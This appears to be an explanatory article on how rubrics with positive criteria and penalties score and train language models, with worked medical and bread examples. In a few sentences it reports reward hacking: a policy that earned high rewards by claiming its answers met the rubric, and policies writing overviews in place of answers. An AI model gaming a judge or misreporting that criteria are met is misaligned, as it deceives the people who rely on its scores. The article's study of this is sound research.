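# Scoring rubrics for LLM behaviour: positive criteria, penalties and their side effects

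## What a scoring rubric is and how it yields a score

A scoring rubric is a list of criteria, each worth a stated number of points, for marking a piece of work. The idea comes from education, where a rubric turns a teacher's general impression of an essay into marks that another teacher could reproduce. Developers of large language models, the AI systems that write text in reply to a prompt, now use rubrics to mark their models' replies. They need rubrics most where no program can check an answer. A script can check whether a sum is correct, for example, but not whether an accurate reply to a patient's question leaves out the most important point or uses too much jargon.

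### The bread rubric

Suppose a user asks why bread goes stale faster in the fridge. Answer A explains in plain prose that the starch in bread recrystallises, and that this happens fastest at about fridge temperature. Answer B gives the same two facts and adds advice on where to keep the loaf, but it puts these few sentences in bullets under a bold heading. Here is a rubric for the question, with the marks each answer earns.

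| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names starch recrystallisation as the cause | +5 | true: +5 | true: +5 |
| States that staling is fastest at fridge temperature | +3 | true: +3 | true: +3 |
| Gives storage advice | +2 | false: 0 | true: +2 |
| Makes a false claim | −4 | false: 0 | false: 0 |
| Uses headings, bullets or bold text in an answer of a few sentences | −3 | false: 0 | true: −3 |
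| **Total** | | **8** | **7** |

Each row is a criterion, a statement about an answer that a reader can mark as true or false. The number beside it is the criterion's weight. A criterion with a negative weight is a penalty. It describes an unwanted trait, so the answer loses points when the reader marks it true.

A judge, usually another language model, receives the question, the answer and the criteria, and marks the answer on each criterion. Each of these marks is a verdict. Aggregation is the rule that turns the verdicts into a single number. The table uses the simplest rule, which adds up the weights of the criteria with a true verdict. Many published rubrics then divide this sum by the highest possible total, here 10, and some set negative scores to zero.

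Answer A wins by a point, although B tells the user more, because the rubric's author chose to deduct three points for formatting. With a two-point deduction the answers would tie at 8, and with a one-point deduction B would win by 9 to 8. The total also doesn't show how an answer earned it. A plain answer that named the cause and gave storage advice but left out the point about temperature would also score 7, though its fault is missing content rather than formatting. Anyone who wants to know what went wrong therefore has to keep the individual verdicts as well as the total.

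Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in their survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, call a list like this one atomic because each criterion is a minimal yes-or-no proposition. An analytic rubric divides quality into a few dimensions, such as accuracy or clarity, and scores each separately. A holistic rubric gives one overall mark, and Chen and colleagues treat it as a precursor of rubrics rather than a true rubric.

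Rubrics also differ in how widely they apply. The first three bread criteria are useful only for that prompt, while the formatting penalty would suit thousands of short questions. Some developers use one general list for every prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that training with a fixed generic list (the response is concise, the response contains correct information) worked less well than training with rubrics written for each prompt, because the generic items missed what a particular question required and how answers to it tended to fail.

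### A rubric from a published training set

Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI released about 20,000 medical questions, each with a rubric that GPT-4o wrote from a reference answer. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit of dose), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is also dangerous. Here is the rubric, slightly shortened:

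| Criterion | Category | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies and applies the formula (base deficit × body weight × 0.3) | Essential | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first 4 hours | Essential | 5 |
| Explains that only a partial correction comes first, to avoid overcorrection | Important | 4 |
| Shows the steps leading to 780 mEq before noting the adjusted dose | Important | 3 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | Important | 3 |
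| Mentions that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis that needs cautious treatment | Optional | 2 |
| Does not mention the risks of rapid overcorrection | Pitfall | −1 |

The positive weights add up to 22, and the only penalty removes one point. If the points are simply added, an answer that worked the formula correctly and then told the doctor to give all 780 mEq at once could still earn 8 points for the formula and the patient's data, minus one for the missing warning. Point values like these reflect much of what a rubric's author believes about a task, and in this rubric a language model chose them.

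For the training runs that used a weighted sum, Gunjal and colleagues replaced the printed weights with one value per category: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. They describe the pitfall items in those runs as positively phrased, so an answer earns the 0.9 by avoiding the fault. In another variant, they showed the judge the whole rubric and had it give a single rating from 1 to 10.

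### Measuring a model and training one

A rubric can be used to evaluate a model after training or to provide the reward during training. In evaluation, a clumsy criterion makes the reported score wrong but does not change the model. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, produces answers, receives a score for each and shifts towards the kind of answer that scored higher. A clumsy criterion used during training therefore changes how the model writes.

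Training often uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to turn scores into changes to the policy. Nine of the 19 methods tabulated in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) use GRPO or an extension of it. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a paper on training models for mathematics. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, 16 of them in the runs of Gunjal and colleagues, and the judge scores each. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores spread). The training step then makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative one less probable, within a limit on how far the policy may move at once. If four answers to the bread question score 8, 7, 5 and 0, the average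 is 5 and the standard deviation about 3.1, so the advantages are roughly +1.0, +0.6, 0 and −1.6. GRPO needs no separate network to estimate how good an answer ought to be, because the group's average serves as the baseline (*DeepDiver*, 2025).

Because GRPO compares each answer's score with the rest of its group, a difference of one point out of ten can become the entire training signal. Suppose the policy has already learned the chemistry, and a group of 16 consists of eight copies of answer A, which scores 8, and eight of answer B, which scores 7. The average is 7.5 and the standard deviation 0.5, so every A gets +1 and every B gets −1. The criteria on starch and temperature, worth eight points between them, contribute nothing to this signal because all the answers meet them. From this group, the policy can learn only to prefer A's plain prose, even at the cost of the storage advice. *Reinforcement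 Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, makes the general point that an advantage in GRPO depends only on how an answer compares with others from the same prompt.

Training is also more likely than testing to exploit flaws in a rubric, because it involves many more judged answers. *Autorubric* (2026), which presents a software framework for rubric scoring, includes a small training run on a subset of 402 prompts with an average of 7.44 expert-written criteria each. The run had 50 steps, with 32 prompts a step and eight answers a prompt, so the judge scored about 12,800 answers at a total cost of about $12. A test on the 81 held-out validation prompts needs only 81 answers. If some phrase leads the judge to mark a criterion as met without the substance behind it, a test may never contain that phrase, but a training run has thousands of chances to produce it and reinforces it whenever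 it raises the reward. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that increasingly earned high rewards by claiming that its answers met the rubric.

A rise in rubric score can overstate how much a model has improved. In the *Autorubric* run, the average score on the validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795. But those prompts were also used to pick the best of ten saved versions of the model, so some of that modest gain probably comes from picking a version that scored well by chance.

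### A short history

Written criteria were used to train language models before points were attached to them. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), released by the AI company Anthropic in December 2022, described a way of training a model to be harmless without human labels for harm. It used 16 written principles, many of them near-duplicates. One, for example, was an instruction to choose the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give. For each pair of answers to a provocative prompt, a language model picked the answer that better fitted one principle drawn at random. About 183,000 of these picks, together with human judgements of helpfulness, trained a preference model, a network that scores answers as a rater might, and its scores served as the reward. The criteria therefore shaped the trained model only indirectly, and nobody weighted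 them or added them up. Part of the attraction was that people could read the principles, whereas no one can usefully summarise the tens of thousands of human comparisons that the usual method requires.

Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Prometheus*, trained a 13-billion-parameter judge model, small for its time, to apply whatever rubric a user supplied. Each of their rubrics states one criterion and describes what a score of 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 looks like. GPT-4 expanded 50 handwritten examples into 1,000 rubrics, then generated 100,000 scored answers as training data. On 45 rubrics, the judge's scores correlated with human evaluators' scores at 0.897, against 0.882 for GPT-4, though the judge was also given a reference answer, which makes scoring easier. Shan and Shao credit Rule Based Rewards (2024) with showing that natural-language rules can feed directly into the reward for safety training.

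HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, introduced the format that most later work copies: many criteria for each prompt, positive and negative weights, and a true-or-false verdict on each criterion. It contains 5,000 medical conversations and about 48,000 criteria written by physicians. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues scored their own clinical assistant on it in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (2025), which restates the rules. Weights run from −10 to +10, and the score is the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by the sum of the positive weights. One of their worked examples concerns a haemophiliac who keeps bleeding despite treatment. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the user to call for help in the first sentence or two, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for a specific dose of clotting factor, and it subtracts 10 for failing to send the user for emergency help. The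 assistant's answer mentioned fluids but met no other positive criterion, and it incurred the penalty. It therefore scored 7 − 10 = −3 out of 25, which HealthBench's rule records as zero.

In 2025, two papers used rubrics of this kind in training. Gunjal and colleagues used them as the reward for GRPO with a 7-billion-parameter policy, and reported HealthBench scores up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than those of a policy trained on a judge's unaided 1-to-10 rating. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so part of that gap may reflect a policy that had learned to write answers this particular judge scores highly. The gain on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam with fixed right answers, was smaller, at up to 7%, but is harder to attribute to the judge.

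In the other paper, *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) derived a checklist of yes-or-no questions from each of 130,000 user instructions and gave every item an importance weight from 0 to 100. The judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 on each item, averaged over 25 attempts, and a small program checked items that code could verify, such as a count of commas. Instead of GRPO they used direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy to favour the better of two answers, so the checklist score only determined which answer was better. On InFoBench, a test of following detailed instructions, their policy rose from 78.1 to 84.1. Results on general conversation were more mixed, and an ordinary reward model beat the checklists by a wide margin on one such benchmark, AlpacaEval. After early policies began to write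 overviews of an answer instead of the answer itself, they also had to add an item to every checklist, at the full weight of 100, that required a direct answer without needless material.

In *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, Wolfe finds it hard to credit any single paper with inventing rubrics, because the prompts given to judges became more detailed gradually. More recently, according to *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), the research system DR Tulu revises its rubrics while the policy trains, adding new information as it turns up. Wang and colleagues also use rubrics before reinforcement learning starts. They show the rubric to a larger teacher model, which then guides a smaller model word by word through answers to the questions. The smaller model never sees the rubric.

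## Writing criteria that add points and criteria that take them away

A rubric writer, whether a physician or a language model, must turn a question into a list of statements that a judge can mark without guessing what the writer meant.

### From a question to a list

The rubric's author begins by writing down what a good answer does and what would spoil it. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, train a small model to do this, and its order of reasoning also suits a human author. The model first identifies what the user wants to receive, then lists the explicit requirements and how binding each one is. Next it lists what a competent reader would expect without having to ask, and the ways an answer could fail while looking relevant. In the bread question, the user wants a cause, and a competent reader would probably also expect advice on where to keep the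 loaf instead. An answer about mould would look relevant but miss the question.

Rubric writers tend to list too few of the ways an answer can fail. In the medical training set of Gunjal and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote 20,215 pitfall items for 20,166 questions, almost exactly one each, although some questions must offer more ways to go wrong than others. The model seems to have been following a template. Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar (2026) took the opposite approach in *WHBench*, a test of 47 questions on women's health. They built each question around one particular failure, such as an out-of-date thyroid threshold or the wrong dose of folic acid for a woman who takes the epilepsy drug valproate, so they knew what a bad answer would look like before any model had produced one.

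Researchers disagree about whether the rubric's author should read sample answers at this stage. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, describe an automatic pipeline that shows a strong model's answers to the model drafting the rubric. Liu and Wang withhold sample answers because, they argue, criteria drawn from them describe how the samples differ and can miss a requirement that all of them meet or all of them break. If every sample explained the starch and none mentioned temperature, comparing them would not produce the criterion about temperature. But samples also reveal faults that nobody would have imagined, so it makes sense to write the criteria from the question first and add to them from samples afterwards.

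The next step is to split any criterion that contains more than one requirement. Wang and colleagues reproduce part of a HealthBench rubric for a user whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone, in which one criterion, worth 6 points, reads "Limits texting time and encourages using calls more frequently". If an answer gives only half of this advice, the judge has no correct verdict to give, and judges make more mistakes on compound criteria like this. The weight has to be split along with the criterion, because two criteria worth 6 points each would unintentionally double the value of advice about texting. Splitting also has a limit. Tkachenko and colleagues aim for the fewest criteria that do the job, since each one adds judging cost, noise and work for human reviewers.

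Each remaining criterion must give the judge any information it needs and doesn't already have. In Rubricon, the judge sees the answer and a single criterion but not the question. In *V-Rubrics*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) train a model to answer questions about images, but the judge never sees the image. It therefore cannot mark "counts the people correctly", but it can easily mark "states that there are four people". "Gives the right storage advice" is flawed in the same way as the first of these, because the judge must supply the right advice itself.

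Liu and Wang call a criterion mechanical if a program could decide it from the text of the answer alone, as with a word limit, a forbidden term or a required format. Their judge can check such criteria by writing and running a short Python program, instead of estimating a word count by reading. It called a program in 58.9% of the examples they used to train it. Someone writing a rubric can get a more reliable verdict by restating a vague requirement as a mechanical one, such as "under 80 words" for "brief", but may set a limit that does not suit every good answer.

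### True or false, or a short scale

A true-or-false criterion requires only one decision from the judge, but it discards differences of degree. For example, "Don't keep it in the fridge" and "keep it in a bread bin for two days and freeze the rest" both count as storage advice. An author who cares about the difference can write two criteria, or one criterion with three levels: 0 for no advice, 1 for a warning against the fridge, and 2 for naming a better place. The levels should describe things the judge can find in the answer. With labels such as "poor", "fair" and "good", the judge has to guess how the author would separate them.

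Liu and Wang use both kinds in one rubric. A hard rule is an explicit requirement whose violation makes an answer unacceptable, and the judge marks it 0 or 1. A principle is a quality that comes in degrees, and the judge marks it from 0 to 100. The score is the number of hard rules met plus the sum of the principle marks divided by (101 × the number of principles). Dividing by 101 rather than 100 keeps the second part below 1, so principles only affect the ranking of answers that meet the same number of hard rules. An answer that meets three hard rules and earns 40 and 50 on two principles scores 3 + 90/202, or about 3.45, while one that meets two hard rules and earns full marks on both principles scores about 2.99.

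This works well for instructions with firm requirements, such as a word limit and a set format. It is less suitable where requirements differ in importance, since every hard rule counts the same and quality elsewhere cannot make up for breaking one. In the bread rubric, a hard rule against bullets would count as much as a hard rule on naming the right cause.

### Criteria for every prompt and criteria for one

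Universal criteria, such as the bread rubric's penalty for false claims, apply to every prompt. They are easy to write and review, and they make results comparable across questions.

They also make it easy to be vague. Gunjal and colleagues tried a fixed list of four equally weighted items, which trained a weaker policy than rubrics written for each prompt. The items covered correctness, completeness, concision and practical value, and each combined several judgements. The last, for example, required an answer to meet the user's practical needs, provide actionable information and be genuinely helpful. For the bread question, the prompt-specific counterpart is "tells the user where to keep the loaf". The comparison therefore tested vague wording as well as generality, and a sharper universal list might have done better.

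A universal criterion also needs a stated condition for when it applies. The formatting penalty in the bread rubric, for example, covers only answers of a few sentences. Without a condition, the judge has to invent a verdict for every prompt where the criterion is irrelevant.

### Two ways to write a penalty

An author can write a criterion that describes the fault and give it a negative weight, or write one that describes avoiding the fault and give it a positive weight. Using the wrong sign with either wording rewards the fault. The table shows all four combinations of wording and sign for false claims in the bread rubric, with a judge that reads each criterion literally.

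| Wording | Weight | Answer with a false claim | Answer without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a false claim | −4 | true: −4 | false: 0 |
| Makes no false claim | +4 | false: 0 | true: +4 |
| Makes no false claim | −4 | false: 0 | true: −4 |
| Makes a false claim | +4 | true: +4 | false: 0 |

Tian and colleagues word their pitfall items as avoiding a fault, so a verdict of 1 always means that the answer did well. A confirmed violation forfeits that item's points and also cancels credit earned on other items. In HealthBench, negative criteria describe the fault itself, and an answer that meets one loses points.

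Both correct methods put the same four points between a clean answer and a faulty one, but their final scores differ because avoidance criteria raise the highest possible total. In the bread rubric, answer A scores 8 out of 10, or 0.80, and answer B scores 0.70. Rewriting both penalties as avoidance criteria raises the maximum to 17 and the scores to 15/17 (0.88) and 14/17 (0.82). An answer of just "I don't know" rises from 0 to 0.41, since it makes no false claims and uses no bullets. A benchmark built this way makes weak models look better than they are and narrows the gaps between models.

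GRPO training gives the same result whether a rubric penalises a fault or rewards avoiding it. Within a group of answers, switching from the penalty to the reward adds the same constant to every score and divides every score by a larger maximum. GRPO cancels both changes when it subtracts the group's average and divides by the spread. The two wordings are no longer equivalent if an answer's reward cannot fall below zero, as with the weighted sum in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a paper on rubric training for medical advice and other tasks. With penalties, an answer with one serious fault and an answer with three may then both score zero, so training treats them the same. Rewarding avoidance keeps their scores different because the total is never negative.

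The wording of a criterion also determines how a judge's doubts affect the score. Maurya and colleagues instruct their judge to start every criterion at "fail" and to change it only if the answer clearly meets the requirement. Under this rule, an answer the judge is unsure about gets no points for "makes no false claim" but avoids the penalty for "makes a false claim". The stricter first wording may be right for a medical rubric, but for matters of style a rubric's author would usually prefer to deduct points only when the fault is obvious.

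A program can also convert penalties into positive criteria after the judge has finished. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* defines compliance with a penalty as one minus the judge's verdict and multiplies it by the absolute value of the penalty's weight. The judge can then report whether the fault is present, and the response still earns points for avoiding it.

### When the wording and the sign disagree

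The neck-pain rubric also contains an item worth −5 that begins "Does not advise on seeking professional help" and goes on to list warning signs such as tingling and numbness. The arithmetic is correct, because an answer loses 5 points only if it omits the advice, but the judge has to return "true" for the worse answer, the one that omits it.

To prevent slips, Wang and colleagues instruct the judge to "return true if the response exhibits the undesirable behavior" for criteria with negative points. Here the undesirable behaviour is an omission, so the judge has to return "true" when the advice is missing. A judge that mistakenly treats "true" as "good" takes 5 points from the answer with the advice and none from the answer without it, so the answer with the advice ends up 5 points behind instead of 5 ahead. The item's wording also doesn't settle whether the fault is present when an answer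 recommends a doctor for numbness but says nothing about headaches.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a judge prompt that has nearly the same rule and lists a weight and a polarity label beside each criterion. Such a rule works only if the judge's input includes the sign of each criterion. Tkachenko and colleagues' judge receives only the answer and the text of the criterion, so its input would not show that a criterion describes a fault. They avoid this problem by using only positive weights.

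The rule also assumes that every criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, and authors do not keep to this. Gunjal and colleagues describe their pitfalls as positively phrased, but their instructions to the model that wrote the medical rubrics require the opposite. Each pitfall must begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends" and carry a weight of −1 or −2. Their two example rubrics are also inconsistent with each other. The sodium bicarbonate rubric deducts a point from an answer that does not mention the risks of overcorrection, which fits the rule. A chemistry rubric about the solubility of boric acid gives a negative weight to the statement that the answer must not make a certain mistake. Read literally, this deducts a point from every answer that avoids the mistake.

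If the sodium bicarbonate item was used in training as printed, with the positive weight of 0.9 that Gunjal and colleagues assigned to pitfalls, it would reward answers for leaving out the warning. They may well have reworded the items first, as their description of positive phrasing implies. Anyone who reuses the published rubrics should check whether meeting each pitfall criterion is good or bad before giving it a weight.

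Omissions are better scored with positive criteria. "Mentions the risks" checks the same thing as "does not mention the risks", without the negation. Penalties are better kept for faults that a reader can point to in the answer, such as a wrong dose or a needless heading. The judge then looks for the fault and marks the criterion "true" if it finds it.

This advice is based on the logic of the instructions, not on measured error rates. A developer can measure the problem for a particular judge by writing the same set of faults both ways and having the judge mark the same answers with each version. The two verdicts on each fault should be opposites. If the judge returns "true" to both or "false" to both, at least one verdict is wrong. Finding these cases requires no human labels.

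Gunjal and colleagues tested whether penalties improve training, using rubrics that o3-mini wrote from reference answers. On 1,000 held-out HealthBench prompts, a policy trained with the full rubrics scored 37.2%, and so did one trained without the pitfall items, which are the penalties. Keeping only the essential items lowered the score to 34.9%, so the other positive criteria helped. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the pitfalls were too generic to catch real errors, because anticipating how a model will fail often takes human expertise. Confusion over whether meeting a pitfall item is good or bad would also weaken the penalty. The result concerns penalties written by a language model, roughly one per question, and is weak evidence about penalties for faults that someone has observed.

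### Losing points twice for one fault

The sodium bicarbonate rubric gives 4 points for explaining that only a partial correction comes first, to avoid overcorrection, and takes away 1 point for not mentioning the risks of overcorrection. An answer that ignores overcorrection therefore scores 5 points lower, out of a maximum of 22, than one that covers it, which is a larger difference than the weight of either item. GPT-4o's instructions encouraged such pairs. Their sample items include an optional criterion for stating that the final answer is (B) and a pitfall for not mentioning (B) as the correct answer.

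A rubric may deliberately pair a positive criterion with a penalty for the same behaviour. HealthBench's haemophilia rubric gives 10 points for an early instruction to call for help and takes away 10 for not sending the user for emergency help at all. An answer that puts the instruction near the end earns 0, so the pair separates three kinds of answer. The pair in the sodium bicarbonate rubric has no middle level worth distinguishing, because an answer that explains why overcorrection is dangerous has almost always mentioned the risk.

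Plain duplicates with positive weights have the same effect, because a policy that learns to meet a duplicated criterion earns its points twice. In the medical rubrics used in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, 11.3% of the criteria were duplicates, or two to three in a typical rubric of 20 to 30 criteria.

Penalties overlap less visibly, because two of them can describe different faults and still apply to the same sentence. Suppose the bread rubric had a second penalty for advice that would make the bread worse. An answer that recommended the fridge as the best way to keep bread soft would trigger both that penalty and the one for false claims. The rubric's author may want such a harmful error to lose more points, but should choose the total deduction deliberately. To find the total deduction for a fault, an author can take a good answer, introduce only that fault, and add up the points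 on every criterion whose verdict changes.

### Three criteria rewritten

The items below come from the HealthBench neck-pain rubric and the boric acid rubric. The originals appear in shortened form.

| Original | Trouble | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Limits texting time and encourages phone calls (+6) | Two requirements in one; no written answer can limit anyone's texting | Advises the user to spend less time texting (+3). Suggests phone calls in place of some texting (+3) |
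| Does not advise on seeking professional help if any of several symptoms worsens or develops (−5) | A negated statement with a negative weight; unclear when the answer covers only some symptoms | Advises seeing a professional if symptoms such as numbness, tingling or weakness appear or get worse (+5) |
| Must not wrongly assume that Ksp values determine the solubility of boric acid (−1) | The text describes good conduct, but the weight is negative | States that a Ksp value determines how well boric acid dissolves (−1) |

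In the second row, "such as" matters because Wang and colleagues' judge follows a rule that an answer need not include every example after those words. Changing −5 to +5 keeps the 5-point difference between the careful and careless answers, but it also adds 5 to the highest possible total, so every other criterion becomes a slightly smaller share of the score. In the third row, Ksp is a constant that describes how readily salts dissolve, and boric acid is not a salt. A penalty works well here because the judge can look for a definite statement. Whether one point is enough for a basic chemistry error is a separate question about weights.

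### WHBench's 23 criteria

Maurya and colleagues apply the same 23 criteria to all 47 of their questions. Each criterion has two numbers, the points an answer gains by passing and the points it loses by failing. Four criteria, marked with an asterisk, have three levels, which allow partial credit.

| Category | Criteria (points for passing / failing) | Range in points |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy | Core conclusion (+6/−3), numerical precision (+5/−2), guideline alignment* (+4/−2), no factual errors (+4/−3) | 29 |
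| Completeness | Clinical considerations* (+5/−2), differential diagnosis* (+3/−1), follow-up and monitoring* (+3/−2), patient-specific factors (+3/−2) | 21 |
| Safety | No unsafe commission (+6/−5), no unsafe omission (+5/−4), urgency (+5/−4), contraindications (+4/−2), dosage (+4/−3) | 42 |
| Communication | Calibrated certainty (+3/−2), evolving evidence (+3/−2), internal consistency (+3/−2) | 15 |
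| Instruction following | Answers the question (+6/−2), compliance with format (+2/−1) | 11 |
| Equity | Social determinants of health (+3/−2), avoids bias (+3/−3) | 11 |
| Uncertainty | Appropriate uncertainty (+4/−3), escalation and referral (+5/−4) | 16 |
| Guideline adherence | Grounded in citations or guidelines (+3/−2) | 5 |

A pass always means the answer did well on that criterion, even for criteria such as "no unsafe commission" (the answer recommends nothing dangerous), so the judge never has to reverse a verdict. The raw total runs from −58 to +92, and Maurya and colleagues convert it to a percentage by adding 58 and dividing by 150.

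Adding the 58 back cancels the penalty on every failed criterion and raises the value of every passed criterion by the size of its penalty. A failure on "no unsafe commission" then contributes 0 of the 150 points and a pass contributes 11, as if the criterion had a positive weight of 11 and no penalty. For a true-or-false criterion, only the sum of the points for passing and the points deducted for failing affects the final score.

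Maurya and colleagues intend these uneven penalties to prevent a well-formatted but dangerous answer from scoring well, but the weights do not guarantee that. An answer that fails only "no unsafe commission" scores 92.7%. If it also fails "no unsafe omission", it scores 86.7%, still above the 80% that WHBench requires for the label "Correct". In practice, a dangerous answer often fails other criteria too, but the published averages show that a model can score higher overall while failing the safety criteria more often. In the March 2026 tests, GPT-5.4 averaged 66.8% and failed at least one of the two safety criteria on 47.5% of its answers, while Mistral Large averaged 60.2% and failed at least one on 30.5%. Only a rule that overrides the total, such as a veto, would guarantee that a dangerous answer cannot score well.

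Some criteria also appear to overlap. Judging by their names, an answer that doesn't send a patient with an emergency to hospital could fail the criteria for unsafe omission, urgency, and escalation and referral together. Each is worth 9 points after the conversion, so the answer would lose 27 of the 150 points, or 18% of the scale, for one mistake. That may be a reasonable deduction, but no single row shows the total.

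The list also applies universal criteria to questions that they don't fit. Maurya and colleagues designed two of the 47 questions to test whether a model notices an emergency, yet models passed the urgency criterion on 88.7% to 100% of their answers. Many of those passes probably came from questions with no emergency to notice. Four questions were designed around health equity, and models passed the criterion on social determinants of health, meaning circumstances such as income or access to care, on only 0.7% to 19.1% of answers. Maurya and colleagues see this as a universal blind spot. Part of it may come from the question set, since a good answer on whether laptop heat affects fertility doesn't seem to need to discuss insurance. A third verdict, "not applicable", would deal with both cases if it removed the criterion's points from that question's total.

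Alongside the 23 criteria, WHBench gives the judge material specific to each question: four to six answers by clinicians, a clinical checklist and a note of the failure that the question is meant to expose. The "Core conclusion" criterion can therefore stay the same for all 47 questions while the checklist supplies its content. The clinicians' answers average 94 words, against 200 to 500 for a typical model, and with so many criteria a short answer may not earn full points. Scoring the clinicians' answers with the rubric would show whether it penalises their brevity.

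WHBench also offers some evidence on scales. Maurya and colleagues had two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, mark the answers separately, and measured their agreement with kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.50 on completeness, where three of the four criteria use three-level scales, but only 0.29 on communication and 0.19 on uncertainty, where every criterion is true or false. The categories differ in subject as well as format, so these figures can't isolate the effect of the scale. Still, agreement was low on criteria as loose as "appropriate uncertainty" despite the true-or-false format, and Maurya and colleagues recommend tighter definitions and worked examples for the subjective criteria.

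### Rubricon's filters as a checklist

Tkachenko and colleagues automate the search for bad criteria. Their pipeline drafts five rubrics for a prompt, keeps the best, adds missing criteria and removes misleading ones. The rules it applies along the way also serve an author who works by hand:

1. The criterion has an explicit condition for passing.
2. The judge can mark it from the answer and the criterion alone.
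3. It tests one requirement.
4. It makes sense without reference to another criterion or verdict.
5. At least one sample answer fails it.
6. Answers from a strong model pass it at least about as often as answers from a weak model.
7. An evasive or shallow answer cannot pass it.
8. Every explicit requirement in the prompt has a criterion.
9. A reviewer who sees only the task and an answer finds no serious fault or gap that the rubric overlooks.

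For the last rule, a model writes some answers that are deliberately bad in ways the current rubric may not catch, and others meant to satisfy every criterion. A separate model reviews each answer without seeing the rubric, and the pipeline turns relevant faults that no existing criterion covers into new criteria.

Rule 6 depends on the strong–weak edge, which is the strong model's pass rate on a criterion minus the weak model's. To measure it, the pipeline collects five answers from the strong model and three from the weak one, and has the judge mark each answer three times on each criterion. If the strong answers pass 12 of their 15 markings and the weak answers pass 3 of their 9, the edge is 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47. The pipeline removes any criterion whose edge is below −0.10.

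Eight answers are so few that a single one can decide whether a criterion is kept. If all three weak answers meet it and one of the five strong answers does not, the edge is −0.20 and the pipeline deletes it. The rule also assumes that the stronger model is better in every respect, which is doubtful for absence-based criteria. Suppose a strong model writes long, heavily formatted answers and a weak one writes short, plain ones. A criterion that rewards plain prose would have a negative edge, and the pipeline would delete it as misaligned, even if users prefer plain prose.

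Rule 5 raises a similar difficulty. Tkachenko and colleagues want to exclude basic criteria that any existing model would pass, since these cannot separate one answer from another. Liu and Wang keep requirements that every acceptable answer meets, even if the sample answers don't differ on them. Dropping such criteria saves money when ranking finished models and doesn't change the ranking. It can be a mistake in training, though, because a policy that never recommends a dangerous dose today may start to do so after thousands of updates, and no criterion would penalise it.

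The evidence partly supports both positions. Tkachenko and colleagues report that Rubricon's scores agreed with those of expert-written rubrics 9% more closely than the best competing method's, and that a 9-billion-parameter model trained on its rubrics did 4.5% better on HealthBench than one trained on the strongest alternative. Liu and Wang rewarded their rubric-writing model for criteria that separated preferred answers from rejected ones. The resulting rubrics picked the preferred answer more often but matched the experts' rubrics less well. A rubric author who uses such filters should therefore apply rules 5 and 6 to criteria that add points, and keep penalties for serious faults even if no sample answer has committed them.

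## Penalising formatting and length

The bread rubric deducts three points from an answer that puts a few sentences under a bold heading. Penalties like this correct for a known bias in many judges and reward models, which give higher scores to longer or more heavily formatted answers even when those answers contain no more information. Without a penalty, that bias can carry over into a ranking or a trained policy.

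### Judges' preference for markdown

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured how markdown (headings, bullets and bold text) affects judges' choices. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 50 pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown and one in plain prose. Five judges compared each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time. They could declare a tie, and an unbiased judge would do so for every pair. The bias score is the share of comparisons in which a judge chose markdown minus the share in which it chose prose, so a judge that chose markdown 88% of the time and prose 12% would score +0.76.

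Two people also read 30 of the pairs and picked the answer they would rather read and use.

| Judge | Bias score, all 50 pairs | Chose markdown, 30 pairs | Chose prose, 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | 97% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | 90% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | 83% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | 73% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | 53% | 40% |
| Two human readers | not measured | 57% | 43% |

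Four of the five judges chose markdown much more often than the readers did. Llama's 73% understates its preference, because it called most of the remaining pairs ties and chose prose only once in 30.

The human figure is uncertain. The two readers, one of whom was Soumik, agreed on only 53% of the pairs, about as often as they would by chance. Because there were so few pairs, the human figure also has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. Even a human rate of 70% would be lower than all four judges' rates, though only just below Llama's.

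An even split justifies a penalty just large enough to cancel the judge's bonus for formatting, since it doesn't show that readers dislike markdown. A larger penalty needs another reason, such as a product that displays replies as plain text.

The preference also depends on the subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown in every comparison on mathematics questions, but on creative writing they scored only +0.25 and 0, and GPT-4o favoured prose (−0.45). Each of these figures comes from 20 comparisons. Markdown may well make a worked calculation easier to follow, so part of the preference could be justified. Soumik does not report the readers' choices by subject, which would help to show whether it is.

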